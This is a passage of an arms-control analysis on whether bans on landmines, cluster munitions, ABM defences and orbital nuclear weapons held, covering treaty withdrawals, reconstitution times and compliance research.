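Landmine Monitor 2026, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found that 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Global Rift, which relays these figures, also reports that 32 parties have cleared every minefield they knew of. Croatia became the latest to finish in early 2026, about three decades after its war ended. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

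Clearance continues, though more slowly than before. The mine-clearance charity MAG reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,453 anti-personnel mines destroyed worldwide in 2025. Nearly all of the cleared land was in states that belong to the treaty. Finland plans to order almost nine times as many mines as were destroyed that year.

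The parties to the cluster convention have done even better on stockpiles. Handicap International reports that 42 of them have destroyed all 1.49 million munitions they declared, which contained 179 million submunitions, and that no party has any declared stock left. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the convention in May 2008. The mine ban nearly matched that record for many years. The clearest exception before the war in Ukraine was Yemen, which admitted that its forces had laid mines in 2011.

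Casualty figures are a poor measure of whether the parties complied. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and 84 per cent were civilians, according to *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Rising, 2026), an Associated Press report on the Monitor. NTB's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) breaks most of that total down into 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, and the count includes people hurt or killed by unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines. In Syria the number rose by more than half, largely because people were returning home after the civil war.

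The same is true of cluster munitions. They killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, which has not joined the cluster convention. MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026) puts the increase over the previous year at nearly 240 per cent.

Supporters of the mine ban also credit it with restraining states that stayed out. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but Global Rift argues that the major holdouts largely avoided laying anti-personnel mines for years because the treaty had made the weapon shameful. The United States has not used them on any scale since the 1991 Gulf War, and for a long time it also declined to sell them. Shame may explain part of this, but American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also had little reason to lay mines, because they were mostly patrolling roads and villages, where minefields would have hindered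 their own movement.

The stigma didn't stop countries outside the treaties from using these weapons when they saw a need. The 2026 Monitor found new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. It also found evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, which are both parties to the mine ban, though the researchers could not confirm who had laid them. Restraint over cluster munitions is even weaker. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the UN's yearly resolution supporting the cluster convention, and Russia cast the only other vote against it.

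Finland is better evidence that the mine ban changed what a government did. It joined in 2012, although its armed forces had not recommended giving up their mines. They had about a million, roughly 800,000 small blast mines and 230,000 tube-shaped ones, and the army thought them well suited to a conscript force defending a long border. Finland destroyed them anyway and spent about 300 million euros on replacements, according to the Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee. It bought drones, anti-tank mines, night-fighting equipment and rocket launchers that can fire cargo rounds, the type that carries submunitions. Finland has never joined the cluster convention, so giving up one kind of indiscriminate weapon may have increased its interest in another.

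### Five withdrawals and one suspension

Lithuania became the first state to leave either treaty when its withdrawal from the cluster convention took effect on 6 March 2025. That September, Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025), said the withdrawal had already affected the mine ban and warned of "a wider domino effect". Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Lithuania's example may have made leaving easier, but all five countries border Russia, and its invasion of Ukraine would by itself explain the withdrawals from both treaties. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the mine ban over roughly the same period, and it now has 162 parties.

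The exit clause requires a party to notify all the other parties, the UN secretary-general and the Security Council, and to explain its reasons in full, according to *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä*, the Finnish government's bill that proposed leaving. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the UN receives the notice, but a state that is fighting an armed conflict at that point remains a party until the conflict ends. The cluster convention has the same rule.

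The drafters evidently wanted the ban to hold when armies would be most tempted to break it. But a government that fears an invasion has good reason to leave early, since it can't leave once the invasion has begun. Finland would have taken a considerable risk by staying in the treaty until it was sure that it needed mines. A clause that let states leave during a war might have kept some of the five in for longer, but the ban could then have lapsed in the very circumstances it was written for.

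Ukraine was still a party to the mine ban treaty when Russia invaded, and it could not complete a withdrawal while the war continued. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines since the full-scale invasion of 2022 has given it "an asymmetric advantage". Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the suspension unlawful, and Canada, the UN and legal experts agree that the treaty does not allow it. Their reading is hard to fault, because the treaty applies under any circumstances and has a special rule that keeps states at war bound by it. Those terms would mean very little if an invaded party could suspend the treaty by letter.

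Ukraine has also laid mines, which Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) describes as a grave breach. By the test used for the other treaties, the mine ban has held among most of its parties but failed in Ukraine. Other parties have called Ukraine's mine-laying a violation, but few seem willing to press a country that is defending itself against invasion.

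### Deterring Russia and protecting civilians

The case for leaving is based on the war in Ukraine, where Russian minefields slowed the Ukrainian counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 and Ukrainian troops lost time and lives clearing them. The Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee concluded that mines are cheap and reliable, and that they keep working when an enemy jams radio links. They suit Finland's forests, thin road network and conscript army, and its border with Russia is 1,340 kilometres long. The committee particularly stressed *miinakauhu*, the terror that mines cause in advancing soldiers, which it said no other weapon could replace. It also argued that the mere possibility of Finnish mines makes an attack harder to plan.

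The evidence from 2023 is less specific to anti-personnel mines than this suggests. Russian defences combined them with anti-tank mines, which were legal all along, and with trenches, artillery and drones. Anti-personnel mines make anti-tank mines harder to remove by hand, but nobody can tell from the outcome how much that added. The Finnish military's assessment of the benefit is classified, but committee members read it and found it convincing.

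Finland says that it will not lay mines in peacetime, and that in a war its soldiers would record every minefield on a digital map. It also remains bound by an older agreement, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which forbids mines that detectors cannot find and allows mines with an unlimited life only inside marked areas. These are real safeguards, but the army doesn't want every safeguard available. Its inspector of engineers, Colonel Riku Mikkonen, told AFP in *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines* (2026) that he would "rather not have" mines that disarm themselves, because they do so after three or four months and a war can last much longer.

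Opponents of the withdrawals emphasize the harm that mines do after a war. The Red Cross, in *These weapons belong in the past* (2026), describes damage that lasts for decades. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025) adds that civilians bear the consequences while donors' support for clearance is falling. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) urged the remaining parties to condemn the withdrawals and reject any wartime suspension of the treaty. Canada still calls the treaty "a core priority", though all five countries that left are its NATO allies.

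Finnish minefields would probably harm far fewer civilians than those in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines widely and almost two-thirds of townships now have some contamination. Few people live along Finland's eastern border, and a government that keeps maps can clear its own fields later. But it can do so only if it still controls the land and the maps are right, and armies under attack have sometimes lost territory or kept inaccurate maps. Campaigners argue more convincingly that if a rich state with a modern army and powerful allies says it cannot do without mines, poorer states with worse neighbours can say the same.

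The withdrawals have also complicated relations within NATO. Sweden, which remains a party, leads the allied force that is to be based in Finland. Swedish soldiers may not help anyone lay anti-personnel mines. The Finnish committee heard that the problem could be solved, but asked the government to agree quickly on a common approach with its allies.

### Finland's timetable

The table counts from 1 April 2025, when Finland's president and senior ministers decided to begin preparing to leave the landmine ban, according to a Finnish Parliament record. Most of the later dates come from Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026), which draws on the Finnish military's newspaper. The last three steps are plans as of October 2026.

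| Date | Step | Months since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | Leaders decide to prepare withdrawal | 0 |
| 19 June 2025 | Parliament approves | under 3 |
| 10 July 2025 | Finland notifies the UN | 3 |
| 10 January 2026 | Withdrawal takes effect | 9 |
| By end of 2027 | Army signs contracts | up to 33 |
| By 2028 | Production begins in Finland | about 33 or more |
| 2030s | Makers complete the order of one million | at least 57 |

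Finland needed nine months to make mines legal again, including the six-month notice period. Reconstitution time is defined as starting at the lawful exit. Finland should have its first mines about two years after that, and its full stock after at least four. The order averages 100 euros a mine.

The schedule has already slipped. In January 2026 the Defence Forces expected the first mines in 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026). In February Mikkonen thought the shortage would end within two years. By October the army had signed no contracts and hoped to sign them by the end of 2027.

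Training resumed first. Less than a month after the exit, AFP watched a conscript near Kajaani connect a tripwire to a hidden mine. The army had no stock of anti-personnel mines, so it was practising with Claymores. Lieutenant Joona Ratto, who was teaching the conscripts, said his unit was still working out the most effective way to use them. Some practical skill had evidently faded in thirteen years, although the engineering knowledge remained.

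The technology is simple, so something else must cause most of the delay. The Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee says the slowest stage of developing a mine is testing and approval, which the Defence Forces regulate closely so that a new explosive is safe for the soldiers who handle it. Finland has also had little reason to hurry, because it is at peace and intends to store the mines in warehouses.

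The ban itself explains some of the remaining delay, even though Finland has left it. Mikkonen told AFP that too few foreign sellers remain to meet Finland's needs, because most countries still belong to the treaty. The committee also heard that making mines could damage a company's reputation and reduce its sales of other products in countries that disapprove. It therefore wanted the Defence Forces to lead the development work and offer companies long contracts. About six Finnish companies could make mines, and three had expressed interest by July 2025. A widely supported ban can keep slowing a state that has withdrawn, as long as most other states stay in.

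In an emergency Finland could surely move faster. The army has substantial production capacity of its own, and in wartime it could shorten the tests and skip the tender. Simple pressure mines might then take months, though that is a guess. Armed groups can get mines even faster, because many of them improvise mines from whatever is at hand. The 2026 Monitor reported new mine use by such groups in a dozen countries, from Colombia to Togo. Two years is therefore how long a careful government needs to get an approved weapon in peacetime, and a desperate government could have a worse weapon much sooner.

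Even so, the ban on possession made a large difference. If the treaty had banned only use, Finland would still have had its million mines in depots on the day it left. Because Finland had destroyed them, its neighbours could follow at least two years of votes, official notices and purchasing plans before the first new mine existed. Russia learned of Finland's plans from Finnish newspapers. A secretive government would give less warning, and neither convention has inspectors to compensate. Parties report on themselves, and only about half of the parties to the cluster munition convention regularly submit their yearly updates.

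### Lithuania and Ukraine

Lithuania left the cluster munition convention ten months before Finland left the mine ban, and its legal right to the weapon seems to have come well before any actual weapons. The Cluster Munition Monitor of September 2026, published eighteen months after the exit, lists 18 countries that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and Lithuania is not among them. Its main findings also record no delivery to Lithuania. The government may have bought some quietly, or may have wanted mainly to keep the option open.

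Lithuania also plans to produce anti-personnel mines, according to the title of Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. When Poland left the treaty, its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country wanted to be able to mine its eastern borders. Neither country has published a timetable as detailed as Finland's.

Anti-personnel mines returned in Ukraine before the government claimed the right to use them. The United States, which is not party to the treaty banning them, announced in November 2024 that it would send some, about eight months before Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. Ukraine also still had Soviet mines that it had never finished destroying. With both sources available, Ukraine could bring the mines back in hardly any time.

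Engineers in both Finland and Ukraine could design a mine, so knowledge explains little of the difference between the two countries. Finland had destroyed its stock and found few sellers, while Ukraine still had some of its own mines and received more from an ally. A possession ban delays a weapon's return only if parties destroy their stocks and outsiders don't supply them with more.

### Cluster munitions from outside the treaty

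The supply of cluster munitions outside the treaty is large and growing. The 2026 Monitor found evidence of new production in nine countries: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. None of them is a party to the treaty, so this production doesn't violate it. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons. Five years later, in September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract with the United States to make cluster munitions for the American military, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026).

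Transfers are faster than new production, and some of the planned routes involve parties to the ban. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria belongs to the convention, which forbids its parties to transfer cluster munitions or help anyone else do so. According to Handicap International, press reports also described a Greek plan to supply Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another party, but the Monitor could not confirm any delivery. Russia is already using North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine.

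No party is known to have supplied cluster munitions for a forbidden purpose since the convention took effect in 2010. A shipment by the Bulgarian route could be the first known case. If it goes ahead, the other parties' response will show whether they still treat such help as a violation when they want the recipient to win.

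## Did the bans on deploying missile defences and orbital nuclear weapons survive continued research?

After leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in June 2002, the United States took 25 months to put its first missile interceptor in a silo. Finland expects to need about as long to get its first new landmines, which are far simpler. The United States was quick because the treaty had let it develop and test this kind of interceptor for thirty years. The ban on orbiting nuclear weapons leaves governments even freer to prepare. No state is known to have violated it since 1967, but the United States has said since 2024 that Russia is developing a weapon that would violate it.

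### Why the superpowers agreed to stay undefended

By the mid-1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, was arguing that neither superpower would start a nuclear war if the other could still destroy it after being struck first. A nationwide missile defence would weaken that threat of retaliation. National Academies Press' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* describes the other main objection, that an attacker could overwhelm a defence for much less than the defence cost. The United States was already developing missiles with several warheads each, largely in response to the Soviet defences around Moscow.

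The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* shows that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had not originally sought limits this tight. Soviet leaders preferred them because they had concluded that a race in missile defences was not in their interest. The American plan also let them keep the Moscow system, according to the Archive.

The United States had shut its only missile-defence site, in North Dakota, by 1975, because one site had little military use. At the first five-year review of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in 1977, both governments agreed that the treaty was working and needed no changes. Neither government badly wanted what the treaty banned in those years, so its early record is weak evidence that it restrained either of them.

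### Where research ended and development began

Article V of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned developing mobile and space-based defences but did not define "develop". Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began when a prototype or "breadboard model" (a rough working version) moved from the laboratory to field testing. Earlier work stayed lawful, partly because nobody could check it from outside. Under Article XII, each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and satellites could observe a test range but not the inside of a laboratory.

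The rules were looser for defences at fixed sites on land. The Nixon administration wanted to protect its secret research programme on land-based lasers. The table gives the rules as both governments described them in the 1970s.

| Type of defence | Laboratory research | Field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, on land, with interceptor missiles | lawful | lawful at agreed ranges | limited to the permitted sites |
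| Fixed, on land, with new technology such as lasers | lawful | lawful at agreed ranges | banned unless both sides agreed |
| At sea, in the air, in space or mobile on land | lawful | banned | banned |

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers, particle beams and high-speed interceptors, many of them for use in space. Officials estimated that it would cost $24 billion from 1985 to 1989 and support a decision on deployment in the early 1990s. They described it as research, which the treaty allowed. But nobody could rely on a space laser without testing one in space, and Article V prohibited such tests.

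In October 1985 the administration announced a new reading of the treaty that removed the obstacle. Article II defines a missile defence as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, treated that list as complete, so that Article V did not apply to lasers. They would then be covered only by an attached text, Agreed Statement D, under which the two sides would discuss limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles". On this "broad" reading, the United States could develop and test a laser in orbit, and would need Soviet agreement only to deploy it. Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* similarly argued that the drafters had expected such systems and must therefore have allowed their development.

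Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, reviewed the records and rejected the broad reading in March 1987. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) contains much of the evidence. In 1976 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov had explained that the word "currently" was there to ensure the treaty covered future systems. One of the two senators who voted against the treaty in 1972 did so because it would stop the United States from developing a space laser. Supporters of the broad reading could not find anyone who had explicitly said at the Senate hearings that such work was allowed. The government's own arms control agency gave Congress the traditional reading every year from 1978 to 1985.

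All the American negotiators except Paul Nitze agreed with Nunn, and Nitze had publicly defended the traditional reading as late as May 1985. Nixon had instructed the delegation to ban mobile and space-based defences of every kind, and Karpov had confirmed during the talks that the wording would cover future components.

The traditional reading of the treaty is much stronger than the new one. Sofaer's best argument for the new reading was that Agreed Statement D would be redundant if the treaty already banned future systems. But on the traditional reading, the statement still made clear that neither side could deploy lasers at the fixed sites where it could lawfully test them. De Tar concludes that the new reading would have destroyed the treaty. That seems right for Article V at least, since both sides could have built and tested whole systems in orbit before asking permission to deploy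 them.

Supporters of SDI had reason to object to the strict reading of the ABM Treaty. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a document in the CIA's archive, reproduces a warning that this reading would reduce SDI to "an endless, wasteful research program". Governments seldom spend billions on research they can never test, so a large permitted programme creates pressure to loosen the restrictions.

In late 1987 Congress barred funding for tests that went beyond the traditional reading of the treaty, and it renewed the restriction in later years. The Reagan administration never carried out a test that depended on the broad reading, and the Clinton administration formally dropped that reading in 1993. This is the best evidence that the treaty restrained a government that wanted to do more, but it is not conclusive, because the most ambitious space tests would not have been ready until the 1990s anyway.

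### One word at Reykjavik

In October 1986 Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to eliminate all their long-range ballistic missiles within ten years. In return, Gorbachev wanted both sides to stay in the ABM Treaty for those ten years and to confine work on space-based defences to the laboratory. Reagan accepted the ten years but insisted on keeping the right to do all the research, development and testing the treaty permitted, which his lawyers interpreted as including tests in space. He asked whether Gorbachev would give up a historic opportunity over one word, "laboratory". Gorbachev answered that it was a matter of principle, and they left without a deal.

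Gorbachev's demand was close to what Smith had told the Senate in 1972 about complete space weapons. But the treaty allowed space tests of sensors and other parts too limited to count as components of a defence, and his demand would have stopped those too. No one had settled what counted as a laboratory, and Soviet officials later suggested that it could include test ranges on the ground.

The dispute delayed cuts in existing weapons. Until September 1989, the Soviet Union refused to complete a treaty on long-range missiles and bombers unless the two sides agreed on what the ABM Treaty meant. They did not sign the arms-cutting treaty until 1991. By then SDI was shrinking, and none of its space lasers ever entered service.

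### What satellites could and could not see

American planners also tried to work within the treaty's definitions. They designed an experiment called Zenith Star, in which a powerful laser in orbit would fire at rockets in flight. The Pentagon argued that this would be lawful, partly because the rockets would be accelerating downward rather than climbing like real missiles, and partly because the laser's batteries would need a day to recharge. The Soviet Union could not have checked the batteries without inspecting the satellite. Brent Scowcroft, soon to be national security adviser, suggested a better test in 1988: would Americans object if they saw the Soviets doing the same thing? Zenith Star, which never flew, would have failed this test.

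The Soviet Union committed the clearest violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, years before it could have worked. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, because one deep inside the country could help to guide interceptors. The United States never stopped treating the radar as a violation. A document in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* records the American position that the radar called "into question the viability of the treaty". Soviet leaders denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. It was probably an early-warning radar that they had built inland to save money.

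Satellites were much less useful for judging research. For years the Pentagon warned that a laser at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan could probably attack satellites. Analysts could judge it only by such things as the building's electricity supply and the large device for aiming the beam. When American visitors examined the site in July 1989, the strongest laser they found produced 20 kilowatts, about a hundredth of the power of the largest American weapon laser.

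The ABM Treaty held from 1972 to 2002 by the test used for the other bans. Lamberth and Scharre class it among agreements that worked for a time and then crumbled as technology or politics changed. Politics seems to have mattered more than technology in this case. Research made it easier to leave the treaty, but the United States left because the Soviet Union no longer existed and Washington was more worried about countries such as North Korea.

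### From exit to the first interceptors

The United States eventually deployed a much less exotic weapon than a space laser. It is a rocket that releases a homing device, which destroys a warhead by crashing into it. The army first destroyed a mock warhead this way in 1984. A forerunner of today's interceptor first hit its target in October 1999, and by December 2001 it had succeeded in three of five attempts. These tests were lawful on either reading of the treaty because they used fixed launchers at an agreed test range.

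In the 1990s the Clinton administration built its missile defence policy around how quickly the United States could deploy a defence if a threat appeared. Its "3+3" plan called for three years of development, after which the country would be able to deploy one within another three. Officials at first said the plan complied with the treaty. At a U.S. Senate (1997) hearing, a senator complained that they now seemed to claim compliance only for the development phase.

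Defences against shorter-range missiles provided another lawful route, because the treaty did not ban them and a good one might also stop some long-range missiles. In 1997, American and Russian negotiators agreed on how to distinguish the permitted defences from the banned ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) reports that some members of Congress feared the United States would hold back its own systems to avoid long arguments with Russia. The agreements never took effect. In 2020, one of the shorter-range systems, a ship-based interceptor, destroyed a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile.

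According to Dawn's *The ABM Treaty*, the Bush administration saw Article V as the main obstacle to the missile defences it wanted. The count in the table starts from the administration's withdrawal from the treaty.

| Date | Step | Months since exit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2001 | United States gives notice | −6 |
| 13 June 2002 | Withdrawal takes effect | 0 |
| 15 June 2002 | Work begins on a site at Fort Greely, Alaska | 0 |
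| 17 December 2002 | President Bush orders a first defence for 2004 | 6 |
| 22 July 2004 | First interceptor goes into its silo | 25 |
| 1 September 2006 | An interceptor of the deployed type first hits a target in a test | over 50 |

Work on the homing device had begun around 1990, so the United States had done about twelve years of lawful development when it left the treaty. If the treaty had banned that work too, the first interceptor would probably have taken a decade or more after the exit. As a rough estimate, the permitted work therefore shortened the wait by perhaps eight years. Much of that work was development rather than research. The haste also made the system less reliable. The interceptor failed to leave the ground in December 2004 and again in February 2005, in the first two tests after interceptors went into their silos.

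The six months' notice covered less than a quarter of the time between the announcement and the first interceptor, so the time needed for construction gave Russia more warning than the notice clause did. A better rule might match the notice period to the time needed to build what the treaty restricts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI models, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time.

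The American ground-based force reached 44 interceptors in 2017, most at Fort Greely, and a replacement model is due no earlier than 2028. The interceptors have hit their targets in somewhat more than half of tests and could not stop a large Russian attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger defence, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in orbit. He put its cost at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. The military awarded the first small prototype contracts in November 2025, and the system is still in development.

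The United States had land-based interceptors in silos two years after it withdrew from the treaty in 2002, which had allowed it to develop them. Space-based interceptors, which the treaty had barred it from developing, are still not in service 24 years after the withdrawal. Cost must explain much of the difference, because a defence in orbit needs hundreds or thousands of satellites to keep a few within reach of any launch site. The ban on field testing probably contributed too, because it left the United States with no tested space-based design in 2002.

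### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation crippled several satellites. The next year the superpowers agreed to stop nuclear explosions in space, and in 1967 the Outer Space Treaty banned them from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither superpower gave up much, because a bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to maintain and control than a missile in a silo.

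The Soviet Union nevertheless developed a fractional orbital bombardment system, which would put a warhead into a low orbit and then fire a braking rocket to bring it down before it had gone once around the Earth. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. McNamara revealed the tests in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect. He said they did not violate it because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the test vehicles had carried no nuclear weapons.

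McNamara's second point was sound, but his first was weaker. The treaty forbids states to "place in orbit" a nuclear weapon and does not require the weapon to complete an orbit. An object moving at orbital speed is arguably in orbit from the start. Whether a partial orbit counted would hardly have mattered in practice, because the Soviet Union could have broken the rule only by starting a nuclear war. McNamara may also have wanted to protect a new treaty from an early quarrel over a weapon he thought inferior to ordinary missiles.

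The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers for fractional orbital missiles from 1969. The SALT II treaty of 1979 closed this gap in the ban on orbital nuclear weapons by explicitly banning the missiles' development, testing and deployment. The United States never ratified SALT II, but the Soviet Union had retired the system by 1983. By then, American satellites could detect a launch anywhere, which removed much of the system's advantage. The idea has not disappeared. American officials said that in 2021 China sent a vehicle around the globe that released a manoeuvring glider. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

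### The reported Russian weapon

In February 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. Officials later confirmed that the weapon would be nuclear. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable satellites of many countries, including Russia's own. American officials have linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit with high radiation, but they do not claim that it carries a nuclear weapon. Russia says the satellite tests how equipment withstands radiation. Private tracking companies reported in 2025 that it seemed to have been spinning out of control.

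Russia denies that it plans to put nuclear weapons in space. Even if the American account is right, Russia has not violated the Outer Space Treaty, which does not restrict building such a weapon on the ground. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution that repeated the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit and also called on states not to develop weapons designed for that purpose. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it, objecting that the draft ignored other weapons in space. American intelligence agencies repeated their assessment in March 2025, and no government has publicly reported a nuclear weapon in orbit.

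The orbital ban has lasted twice as long as the ABM Treaty, but it would give less warning if it failed. A missile defence needs radars, silos and dozens of interceptors, which take years to build in view of the other side. A nuclear anti-satellite weapon needs one satellite and one rocket, both of which a state may lawfully have ready. Leaving the Outer Space Treaty takes a year's notice, but a state willing to break it could launch immediately. Other countries would see the launch but could not tell from the ground what the satellite carried. Inspectors with radiation detectors might find a warhead before launch, but the treaty gives no one the right to inspect satellites at that stage.

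## What separates the bans that held from those that failed?

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has held, even though a single launch could break it. Five parties have left the landmine ban, although landmines would take much longer to bring back. How quickly a weapon could return therefore doesn't determine whether states keep a ban, and scholars have proposed several other explanations.

The table compares the cases on the features those explanations use. The Chemical Weapons Convention has two rows because it still lets governments own large quantities of some of the chemicals it covers. The entries on military value are judgements, and reconstitution times marked "perhaps" are rough estimates.

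| Ban | Stage forbidden | Military value | Do forbidden and permitted activity look different? | Verification | Reconstitution time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (gas) | use | high against troops without masks, otherwise low | yes, once someone uses gas | none | hours or days, from existing depots | mixed: held between well-armed powers, failed in Ethiopia and Iran |
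| Chemical convention: sarin, mustard gas | development to use | as above | mostly, in bulk | declarations and inspections | perhaps a year or more | held, apart from Syria |
| Chemical convention: chlorine, tear gas | in practice, close to use only | modest | no, until an attack | mainly investigation after use | hours | failing |
| Biological convention | development to stockpiling | disputed | hardly | none | perhaps weeks or months | mixed: no confirmed use in war, but a huge Soviet programme |
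| Blinding laser protocol | use and transfer | low | hardly | none | perhaps weeks, for a crude device | held |
| Landmine convention | development to use | high for a state that fears invasion by land | mostly | self-reporting | about two years in peacetime | mixed: five exits, failed in Ukraine |
| Cluster munitions convention | development to use | high in a ground war | mostly | self-reporting | unknown, short with foreign supply | held, one exit |
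| ABM Treaty | deployment, and development of some systems | low in the 1970s, higher by 2001 | yes for radars and launchers, no for laboratories | each side's satellites | 25 months | held until a lawful exit |
| Outer Space Treaty (nuclear weapons in orbit) | deployment | low | not from the ground | none before launch | one launch, if the weapon is ready | held |

Some of these outcomes could be classified differently. Syria hid and used sarin, but other states treated this as a violation. The OPCW's Executive Council passed a decision against Syria by 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A stricter judge could call that outcome mixed.

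### Military value and horror

Lamberth and Scharre argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Their main comparison is between nuclear and chemical weapons. A nuclear bomb causes far more suffering than a gas shell, yet most of the world has renounced only gas. Nuclear disarmament remains out of reach because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful politically.

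In the table, military value is a much better predictor than horror of whether a ban held. Blinding lasers and orbiting warheads had the least military value, and both bans have held. Horror predicts little, since few weapons disgust people more than plague, and the Soviet Union still weaponized it.

We often judge a weapon's value by what armies did with it, so a weapon they gave up looks worthless in hindsight. A fair test needs evidence from before the ban, such as budgets or officers' rankings, and that evidence is patchy for these weapons. Value also changes with the enemy and the date. Gas offered Germany little against British infantry in 1940, but it had served Italy well against Ethiopians without masks four years earlier. Mines looked much more useful to Finland after February 2022 than they had in 2012.

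### Complete bans and partial ones

Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans do better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Their examples of such rules failing come mostly from submarine warfare and bombing. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it, which exposed the submarine to attack by even lightly armed merchant ships. Britain and Germany began the Second World War by sparing each other's cities. Then in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler launched the Blitz.

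Tear gas supports Lamberth and Scharre's argument that simple bans hold better, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use it but forbids armies to, and the convention is weakest on this point. But the laser protocol has held even though the distinction between blinding and dazzling is very unclear. The ABM Treaty was complicated too, but they point out that it had only two parties and applied in peacetime. Simplicity probably matters most when soldiers have to apply a rule under fire.

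### Fear of retaliation

The best statistical evidence concerns reciprocity, the tendency of each side to treat the other as it is treated. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a draft of his later book, Morrow (2009) paired the states that fought each other in interstate wars between 1900 and 1991 and judged how each treated the other on nine subjects, from prisoners of war to chemical and biological weapons. He scored each record for how bad and how frequent the violations were, then used the two scores to sort the records into four levels of compliance. Of 947 records, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and 6 per cent none.

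The two sides in a war usually behaved alike. They were at the same level of compliance in 54 per cent of cases and more than one level apart in only 7 per cent. When one side broke a rule for the first time, the chance that the other would also break it within five days was about five in six. Retaliation can deter violations, but it can also spread them, as it did with gas in the First World War.

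The rules on chemical and biological weapons had the best compliance record of any subject. At least one side broke them in 23 of 102 pairs, compared with 88 of 90 for the rules on the treatment of civilians. Morrow argues that soldiers can use gas only if commanders hand it out, whereas any soldier can shoot a civilian. When individuals can break a rule on their own, some violations are accidental or unauthorised, and the enemy may mistake them for policy and respond in kind.

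The figure for gas overstates how well the law worked, though. Morrow counted a state as complying if the specialist histories mentioned no use, and he assumed that any state could have made such weapons. A war between two states that had no gas therefore counted as a success. The violations also fit reciprocity less well than the overall pattern does. Both sides used the weapons in only nine of the 23 pairs with violations, and only one side did in the other 14. We would expect this if governments use gas against people who cannot retaliate.

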